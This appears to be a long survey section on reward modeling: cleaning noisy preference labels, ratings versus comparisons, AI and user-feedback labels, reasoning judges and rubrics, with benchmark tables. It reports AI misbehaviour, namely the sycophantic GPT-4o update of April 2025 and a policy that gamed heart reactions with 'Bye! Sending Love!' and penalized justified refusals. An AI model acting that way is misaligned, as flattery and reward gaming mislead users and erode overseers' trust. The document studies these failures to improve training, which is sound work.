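With weaker checkers, deletion usually works better. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses, trained it further with DPO, and scored its answers with a gold reward model. The table shows some of the average scores. "Reward gap" is essentially the Fudan method with eight reward models, and the votes come from six public reward models.

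| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

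Across the methods that Yeh and Li tested both ways, deleting preference pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Deleting by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. Flipping may look especially bad here because a wrong flip also puts the worse response into the fine-tuning data.

Some of the individual results are hard to believe, though. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs that all six models rejected almost halved the score, but deleting by majority vote, which removes those same pairs and more, raised it by a third. Differences between training runs may be large, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

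Before flipping labels, a developer can have people judge a sample of the disputed pairs without seeing the original label. About 200 pairs are enough to estimate the share of correct flips to within 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 92% from 60%. At the highest price in the Skywork project, this would cost $140.

### An audit of HH

A more recent method looks for labels that contradict those of similar prompts. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the 160,800 training pairs in HH. For each pair, they measured how likely Qwen3.5-9B, the model they planned to train, was to pick the response the labeler had chosen. They then repeated the measurement 15 times, each time adding as an example one of the 15 labeled pairs with the most similar prompts. Adding only one example at a time approximates the Shapley value, a game-theory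 measure of how much a member contributes on average to every possible group.

If the examples make the recorded choice much less likely, the label conflicts with its neighbors. If they make it much more likely, the model usually gave the label a very low probability without them. Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs in both directions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each with the neighbor that contradicted it most. It found a real contradiction in 41% of these comparisons and judged the flagged pair's label wrong in 32%, compared with 15% for randomly chosen pairs.

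They applied the same procedure to the test data and found similar errors. In one, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The labeler preferred a response that suggested a test drive over one that recommended a bus or an Uber.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the training data. The "repaired" version flips 2,890 labels and deletes 974 pairs for which Gemini judged both labels in the comparison wrong. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly, measured against the original test labels and against corrected ones.

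| Training set | Pairs | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45 | 69.18 |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76 | 69.57 |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 152,146 | 68.79 | 69.71 |
| Repaired, first run | 159,516 | 68.55 | 69.48 |
| Repaired, second run | 159,516 | 68.96 | 69.77 |

The best result came from a run on the repaired data and is half a point above the result with uncleaned data, but the other run on the repaired data gained only 0.1 points on the original test. These results don't show whether repair is better than deletion. The run with confirmed errors deleted scored slightly higher than the first repaired run, which used the same version of the training software.

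Song and colleagues also continued training from a shared checkpoint on the repaired and uncleaned sets, using five random seeds for each. Repair improved accuracy by 3.6 points on the 142 test pairs whose labels they had flipped, but by only 0.15 points on the whole corrected test set.

The gains were probably small partly because the audit corrected few of the errors. If 15% of all labels are wrong, as Gemini's verdicts on random pairs suggest, the training set contains about 24,000 wrong labels, and the audit identified 3,873. These results come from DPO, and the comparison measures only how well the policy ranks existing responses. It doesn't show whether a separate reward model would improve or whether the policy writes better answers.

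### Does filtering remove hard or unusual preferences?

The main objection to these methods is that a model's low confidence in a label may reflect the model's limitations rather than an error in the label. A filter based on that confidence could delete hard, rare or minority preferences, and keep every wrong label that matches the model's mistakes. In the example with two error rates of 20%, deletion helped because the errors were independent. If the label and the checker are wrong on exactly the same pairs, they always match and the filter removes nothing.

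Estimates of how much data is suspect depend on the method. In HH, the Fudan reward models disagreed with about 25% of the labels, Gemini rejected 15% in a random sample, and the Cleanlab classifier of Pan and colleagues flagged 39%. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine how the error rate varies from example to example. It therefore assumes a small set of clean labels for calibration. The gold labels in the Skywork project serve the same purpose.

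Human checks, such as those on Skywork's kept and flipped pairs, are the best answer to the objection that filtering confirms a model's errors. They can't settle whether filtering also removes minority preferences, because the checkers may share the majority's view. If labelers split 70–30 in favor of short answers, a filter that has learned the majority preference removes the 30% of labels that favor longer ones, and flipping reverses them. Either way, the data look unanimous, as they do when a loss overcorrects for noise.

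Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded ambiguous ones. They also observe that most benchmark pairs have a clear winner, so standard benchmarks would hardly reveal the problem. The exception is the part of RewardBench 2 with several equally good answers. Of the benchmark's six domains, this is the only one where their 8-billion-parameter model scored below the earlier 70-billion-parameter model (81.2 against 86.2). Size may explain the gap, since their smaller models did much worse there.

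Ambiguous pairs can be kept without forcing them into one direction. *PLC-DPO* (2026) distinguishes correct and flipped labels from pairs that carry no information about preference, and avoids teaching the policy to prefer either response in the uninformative pairs. This suits near ties, such as the two questions about running, better than a 70–30 split, which is itself information about what people want.

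Rare prompts are easier to protect from deletion. When a prompt has no close neighbors, an unusual score may only mean that the examples were irrelevant to it, so Song and colleagues exempted the 2,409 most isolated prompts. Only 39 of them had confirmed errors, so the exemption left few known errors in the data.

Their training run also helps separate hard pairs from wrong ones. After 1,200 steps on the uncleaned data, the model ranked 71% of clean pairs as labeled, about 64% of pairs that Gemini had cleared, and only 41% of confirmed errors. The cleared pairs were harder than average, but the model could learn from them. Deleting all flagged pairs removed almost 5,000 cleared pairs and did not visibly reduce accuracy, although an average over the whole test set could easily hide lower accuracy on a few topics. Gemini and the trained model may also share some biases.

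For small models, deleting hard pairs can help even when the labels are correct. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured their loss on the other half, so each pair's loss came from a model that had not trained on it. Dropping the pairs with the highest loss improved win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset did not help, so those labels were probably not mostly wrong. A substantial minority could still have been wrong, because flipping all of them would also have spoiled the correct ones.

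Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. In the same study, a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 81%. A filter tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger model could learn from.

*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the 5% of HH that looks most demanding, which seems to be the opposite recommendation. The method counts how often each token appears in chosen and rejected responses across the dataset and subtracts one frequency from the other. It then selects the examples on which the model's output probabilities least favor the tokens typical of chosen responses. This compares the model with token frequencies across the whole dataset, not with the label on a particular pair, so an example that is demanding in this sense is not especially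 likely to be mislabeled.

With DPO, the filter and an added loss term raised the average score given by a separate reward model from 57.7 to 61.6. Filtering also cut training time from about 49 hours to 3. On an extended version of the dataset, the filter alone accounted for most of the gain. Helpfulness improved there, but the harmlessness score fell from 74.2 to 70.9, so training on a small subset can raise the average while losing some of the benefit of the full dataset. Zhu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data.

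### Results in trained policies

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested their reward models in reinforcement learning. The table shows the policies' average scores on four chat benchmark tests.

| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
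| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new reward models trained better policies than the old ones in every case, and the best results slightly exceeded those of the official instruction-tuned versions of both models. Training with the earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model made the Llama policy worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The new reward models had far more training data as well as cleaner data, and the training prompts came from the same pool as their preference pairs. A direct test would need a reward model with the same base, trained on the same pool without curation. The Fudan experiment comes closer, because the policies it compared differed only in how their reward models treated the labels. It used one 7-billion-parameter base model and 100 prompts per test,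 and the clear gain on HH was in harmlessness.

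## What the labels record: comparisons, ratings, AI judgments and user clicks

A reward model learns only what its labels record, even when the dataset is clean. A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either was good, and a user can put a heart emoji under an answer that is false. The table lists the main kinds of judgment, with Lambert's dollar estimates for 2026.

| Judgment | Question asked | Usual loss | Information lost | Cost |
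|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which response is better? | Bradley–Terry | How much better, and whether either is good | $1 to over $10 per human label |
| Comparison with strength | Which is better, and by how much? | Bradley–Terry with a margin or weight | Whether either is good | One more answer per pair |
| Rating | How good is this response? | Squared error | Small differences between responses with the same score | One judgment per response |
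| Attribute ratings | How correct is it? How clear? | Squared error for each attribute | How much each attribute matters | Several judgments per response |
| AI label | Any of the above | The same | Where people would disagree with the AI judge | Under $0.01 |
| User feedback | Usually none | Log loss on whether the user reacted | Why users reacted, and what the others thought | Almost nothing per label |

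### Using the strength of a preference

Instead of discarding how strongly annotators prefer a response, developers can build it into the loss. Let m be the stated strength (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better) and Δ again the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Two losses use m:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(Δ)

Suppose annotators called a response much better, so m = 3, and the reward model scores it 1 higher than the other response. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is high because it treats the stated strength as a reward gap the model should reach, although there is no reason "much better" should equal three units of reward. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in the dataset, and doesn't require a gap of any particular size. The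 scaled loss penalizes serious mistakes more. If the model scores the wrong response 3 higher, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss 6.00.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They expect labeling errors to affect it less, because annotators make most of their errors on slight preferences, which count least. But a wrong label marked "much better" counts three times as much as one marked "slightly better".

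### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

A reward model trained on ratings learns to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the annotator's score, so its outputs have a fixed meaning. On the scale from 0 to 4 used in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can discard every response scored below 3, whatever the prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed scale, so it can't be used this way. On RewardBench responses, the rewards from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

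It was hard to tell from earlier datasets whether ratings or comparisons produce the better reward model, because the datasets contained different prompts and responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both for the same responses. Annotators first rated each of two responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and said how strongly they preferred it. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

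Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped the pair if those three still differed widely or averaged to a tie. This left 7,118 pairs, roughly 70% of the original set.

The strength of annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to show.

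All the reward models in the next table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
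| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Comparisons with scaled loss, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the loss took the strength of preference into account. Training on ratings first and comparisons second did best. The row with converted ratings is the important control. It has the same two stages but no new judgments, and it scored no higher than ratings alone, so the improvement to 93.7 seems to come from information in the comparisons. Exaggerating the change between the first and second stage by a factor of 1.52 raised the score to 94.1.

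These differences are small. The researchers also tested several checkpoints of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

A test with trained policies gives stronger support for collecting comparisons directly. The policy trained with DPO on the comparisons scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.8 on Arena Hard, compared with 32.6 and 47.7 for the one trained on converted ratings. Both Arena Hard scores were below the starting model's 55.7. Reinforcement learning with the reward model that scored 94.1 raised the starting model's Arena Hard score to 85.0.

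### Separate ratings for separate qualities

Attribute ratings can show why a response scored badly, but training a policy usually requires a single reward, and the ratings don't determine how much weight each attribute should get. Suppose one response gets 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity, and another gets 2 and 4. With equal weights, the second wins by 3.0 to 2.5. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for clarity, the first wins by 3.1 to 2.6.

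Wang, Bukharin and colleagues chose the weights for their five-attribute model by searching for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench. Even with this advantage, the model scored below the one trained only on helpfulness. With an overall rating, the annotator decides how much each attribute matters, and can weigh them differently for a poem than for a tax question.

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set the weights without a search. They had Llama 3 70B rate responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and measured the entropy of each rule's scores, which is highest when all scores are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The method therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−entropy/2).

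The correlations are strong, but they come from only ten rules, all about safety. The formula also gives the largest weight to a rule that scores every response the same, because its entropy is zero, even though such a rule doesn't help distinguish between responses.

### The instructions end up in the reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended NVIDIA's comparisons to 40,476 pairs covering general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 annotators took part. Those who judged science had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use language models.

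The programmers were told to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked, so their labels reflected more than correctness. A reward model trained only on those labels did poorly on benchmarks where only correctness counts. On the coding part of JudgeBench, it picked the correct program 54.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on all the English data. That part has 42 pairs, so the gap is only five, but the code section of RM-Bench showed the same pattern (65.5% against 69.3%).

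Combining different kinds of labels didn't help either. With the scaled loss, a reward model trained on all the data scored 78.5 on RM-Bench, below the models trained on only the English data (79.9) or only the multilingual data (82.4). Although the multilingual model scored highest, reinforcement learning with it raised Llama 3.3 70B only from 62.4 to 69.8 on Arena Hard, while the English model raised it to 87.0. Each run used the prompts from its own reward model's training set, so the runs differed in more than their labels.

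### Why more votes improved judgments of fact but not of taste

Votes on public forums are a free source of comparisons. *WorldPM* took two answers to the same question and marked the one with more net votes as preferred. Models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84.4 on RewardBench for StackExchange, 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, which means much of what voters reward there also applies to other subjects.

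Scaling up to 15 million pairs reduced the loss on objective and adversarial tests but not on subjective ones. The benefit on objective tests depended on model size, with the 72-billion-parameter model improving on all six and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on none.

The subjective tests used judgments from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. The researchers suspected a conflict over style. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, it slowly improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so it relied less on length. That change would lower its score on a test whose judges favor long answers.

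Results from best-of-n sampling support this explanation. As training went on, the model selected shorter responses. Its results on Arena Hard, where the AI judge's instructions include concision as a criterion, kept improving up to 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge just picks the best output, the largest model did best after 0.6 million pairs.

But style can't explain everything. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, yet more training data still didn't help. Unmeasured differences in taste may explain the rest.

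Forum votes are still useful as preparation for training on a smaller, more carefully labelled dataset. For the largest model, training on votes before HelpSteer2 raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% on mathematics and from 64.8% to 66.7% on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. When the final dataset had 800,000 pairs instead, the gains shrank to 3.7 and 0.8 points.

### Labels written by AI

At Lambert's prices, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human comparisons or more than a million AI ones. A developer can give the AI judge written principles, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI, which introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased.

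This difference matters because more data reduces noise but not bias. Liu, Shi and Sun describe AI labeling statistically as replacing the probability that people prefer a response with the probability that the judge does. Where the judge favors the response that most people reject, more labels only strengthen the error, as with the labelers who couldn't follow technical proofs.

AI judges are known to be biased toward their own responses and those of models trained to write like them. A benchmark can hide this bias when its labels have the same bias. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model with a Skywork reward model whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench that people had labeled, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 had labeled. Part of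 its apparent advantage probably came from predicting GPT-4's judgments well.

That comparison also makes agreement figures hard to interpret. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 matched 86.0% of RewardBench's labels, some of which came from GPT-4. Current judges are much stronger, but a developer still has to check them against labels that didn't come from a similar model.

The qualities language models associate with popular answers also seem to differ from those people vote for. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. It then asked four families of language models to write answers aimed at each level. When aiming for more votes, the models added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, votes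 were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

A formula that predicted the intended level of the AI-written answers failed on real answers, with rank correlations between −0.04 and −0.10. The experiment tested how the models write answers, not how they judge them. Votes also don't measure quality, so a developer who wants accurate medical advice may well favor the models' preferences over users' votes. The experiment still shows that AI labels are a poor substitute when the goal is to predict what users will like.

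Developers can combine human and AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a much larger set of AI labels, and gets better results than mixing the two. Lambert describes sending difficult cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. The Skywork project used human labels to guide its AI judges. Lambert also notes that academic studies often find AI preference labels about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

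### Feedback from users

A product with millions of users produces far more reactions than any team of annotators can, and they come from the people the model is meant to serve. But most users don't react. In the conversations used in *WildReward* (2026), about 82% of follow-up messages expressed no explicit opinion of the previous answer. *WildReward* recovered some implicit approval from these messages and checked whether complaints about refusals were justified. It then trained a reward model to predict ordered levels of satisfaction, and the model did as well as conventional reward models or better.

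*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) also points out that reactions depend both on whether users liked the response and on whether they bothered to show it. Suppose 80% of users like a piece of advice and 2% of those copy it, while 40% like a code snippet and 10% of those copy it. The advice has a copy rate of 1.6% and the snippet 4%, so a model trained on copying would rate the snippet higher, even though fewer users liked it.

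*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a signal in Meta's chatbot, where users can add a heart to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, but the team built a dataset of a million responses in which 10% had hearts. They then trained a model to predict the probability P that a response would get a heart. The loss is −log P for a response with a heart and −log(1 − P) for one without. Raising the share of responses with hearts to 10% inflates the predicted probabilities but should leave the ranking of responses much the same.

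The model's average score predicted the change in hearts in live tests very well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Users gave this policy 9.7% more hearts than one trained without the hearts reward when that reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more when it had a weight of 0.3.

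The higher weight also lowered the helpfulness score further, and safety scores fell at both weights. Users often add a heart when they say goodbye, so under strong optimization the policy learned to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also penalized justified refusals, because users rarely add a heart to them. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.

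*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes similar problems with thumbs-up data. Users tend to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers to useful questions. Thumbs-up rates also differ between image requests and romantic role-play, and a model can score well by recognizing the type of request. After a failed experiment, the team stopped training policies directly on these signals and now uses them only as one of several scores for ranking sampled responses.

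### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user feedback is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

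The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

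The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

Several checks failed to stop the release. Tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence that the model was safe to release, because such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable test and trial results and released the update.

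The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned trials with volunteers before some launches. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback in training. Long-term satisfaction is harder to learn from than a click, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much more difficult to model.

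## Reasoning judges, rubrics and automatic checks as the reward

Developers use most of these labels to train a model that outputs a number without giving reasons. They can instead have a language model write an assessment before it decides, grade each response against a list of criteria, or run a program that checks the answer. These methods need fewer preference labels, or none, but a policy can exploit their errors too.

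### How a reasoning judge learns

A generative reward model ends its written assessment with a score or verdict that a program can extract. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, and the score can serve directly as the reward. A pairwise judge only picks the better of two responses, so the policy's response must be compared with another one. In *R-Align*'s experiments, for example, the policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its response to a fixed one from another model, and −1 otherwise.

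Any capable chat model can act as a judge when prompted, but three projects in 2025 trained judges by reinforcement learning. They treated each preference pair as a question with a known answer and rewarded the judge when its verdict matched the label.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. The team first sampled many assessments, discarded those that gave the wrong response the top score, dropped questions that the model always got right, and fine-tuned on the rest. For some examples they put the correct choice in the prompt, but the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with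 GRPO, using a reward of +1 if the best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise. Without the written principles, the model's average on four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a pairwise judge that first classifies the task. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. Chen, Li and colleagues trained it first on about 8,700 assessments by stronger models, which had seen the correct label, and then with GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 81.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for the same base model trained on the same data to output only the verdict. Most of the difference came from RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, while the gap on RewardBench was only half a point.

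In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used no human preference labels. They made 22,000 pairs of responses in which one was worse by construction. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model produced the worse response by altering the instruction and answering the altered version, so the response was fluent but answered the wrong request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer.

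The J1 experiments also show that a pairwise verdict can depend on which response comes first. Even after training on both orders, the 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of PPE's correctness pairs when the researchers swapped the responses. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders lowered this rate to 28.7%. A pointwise version, trained on the same pairs, scores one response at a time, so order can't affect it. It gave equal scores to 9.4% of pairs and ranked 53.8% correctly, while the better pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9%.

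### What more assessments buy

A generative reward model can write several different assessments of the same response, whereas a scalar one gives that response the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from k assessments. Each score is from 1 to 10, so 32 assessments give a total between 32 and 320, and fewer responses tie. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a scalar model from Gemma 2 27B to predict whether an assessment is correct, and added up only the scores from the half it rated highest.

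DeepSeek-GRM's benchmark scores averaged 67.9 with one randomly sampled assessment, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Filtering raised the average with 32 to 72.8. But a single assessment written without random sampling already averaged 69.9. Compared with that, using 32 times the computation added 1.1 points, or 2.9 with filtering. For J1, voting over 32 assessments added 1.5 points on PPE at 8 billion parameters and 0.8 at 70 billion.

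The gains are small because voting, like collecting more labels, reduces random errors but not bias. If a judge picks the better response in 60% of its assessments of a pair, a majority of 31 independent assessments is right about 87% of the time. If it does so in only 40%, the majority is right about 13% of the time.

### Comparisons with scalar models

The comparison by Liu, Wang and colleagues is unusually fair because they also trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model from Gemma 2 27B on all the compatible training data.

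| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE human preferences | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments | 88.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments, filtered | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

The generative model did much better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two, even with 32 assessments and the filter. Surprisingly, the scalar model did better on correctness, where written reasoning should help most.

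Later scalar models further weakened the case for reasoning judges. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, outscored DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1, which have up to 70 billion parameters, on every benchmark they shared. But it was trained on 26 million curated pairs, more than a thousand times as many as J1, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of data than for the scalar format.

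Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at different levels of effort, on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs with an objectively correct choice.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
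| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |

More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's judgments of reasoning and code far more than its judgments of knowledge. This makes sense, since a judge can work through a proof or trace a program but can't deduce a fact it never learned. The average also makes o3-mini look better because it weights the four categories equally, although 154 of the 350 pairs test knowledge and only 42 test coding. If every pair counts equally, high-effort o3-mini leads by 80.9 to 78.6.

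### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues illustrate RM-R1 with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A version trained without the initial examples preferred a bare list of eleven symptoms because it was comprehensive. The finished model gave accuracy a weight of 40% and correctly chose the other response, partly because it considered "vision loss" not typical of the disease. Eye damage is a well-known complication, but the judge would still have received the full reward because its verdict matched the label.

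*R-Align*, from February 2026, measures how often this happens. In its example, a user froze during a presentation. One response sympathizes and gives advice, while the other lectures on the amygdala. The judge picks the sympathetic response because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write lists instead of sympathizing.

To test a judge, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, using the known label or, for the HelpSteer3 dataset, several people's comments. Gemini then identified the decisive difference in the reference explanation and checked whether the judge had named it. The F-Score is the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the reason are right:

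F-Score = label accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason)

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two judges whose policies diverged sharply in the earlier comparison, had almost the same label accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, so their F-Scores were 30.6 and 44.5. The policy trained with RRM-32B was the one that collapsed.

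Across the judges used for training, the F-Score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the average quality of the resulting policies, compared with only 0.366 for label accuracy. The F-Score's correlation was also above 0.92 on two other benchmarks. However, there were only about seven judges, and much of the gap comes from the collapsed run. For the other six judges, whose policy scores the paper lists, the correlations work out at about 0.90 for the F-Score and 0.81 for label accuracy. The F-Score is thus useful mainly for identifying a bad judge that label accuracy had missed.

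Gemini also had an advantage because the test was built from its own explanations, and only 5.6% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts failed it. A written reason may not be what determined the verdict. To check Gemini's grading, people repeated it for 53 assessments, and their grades agreed well with Gemini's.

As a remedy, *R-Align* proposes rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reason are right. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way gave wrong reasons for 29.2% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. Policies trained with this judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 when the judge was rewarded only for its verdicts and 59.1 when it had neither kind of training. The method needs a reference explanation for every training pair, and most of these came from Gemini.

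### Rubrics

A rubric states the reasons in advance. Each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights, a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. They labeled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and the rubric has four criteria:

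| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

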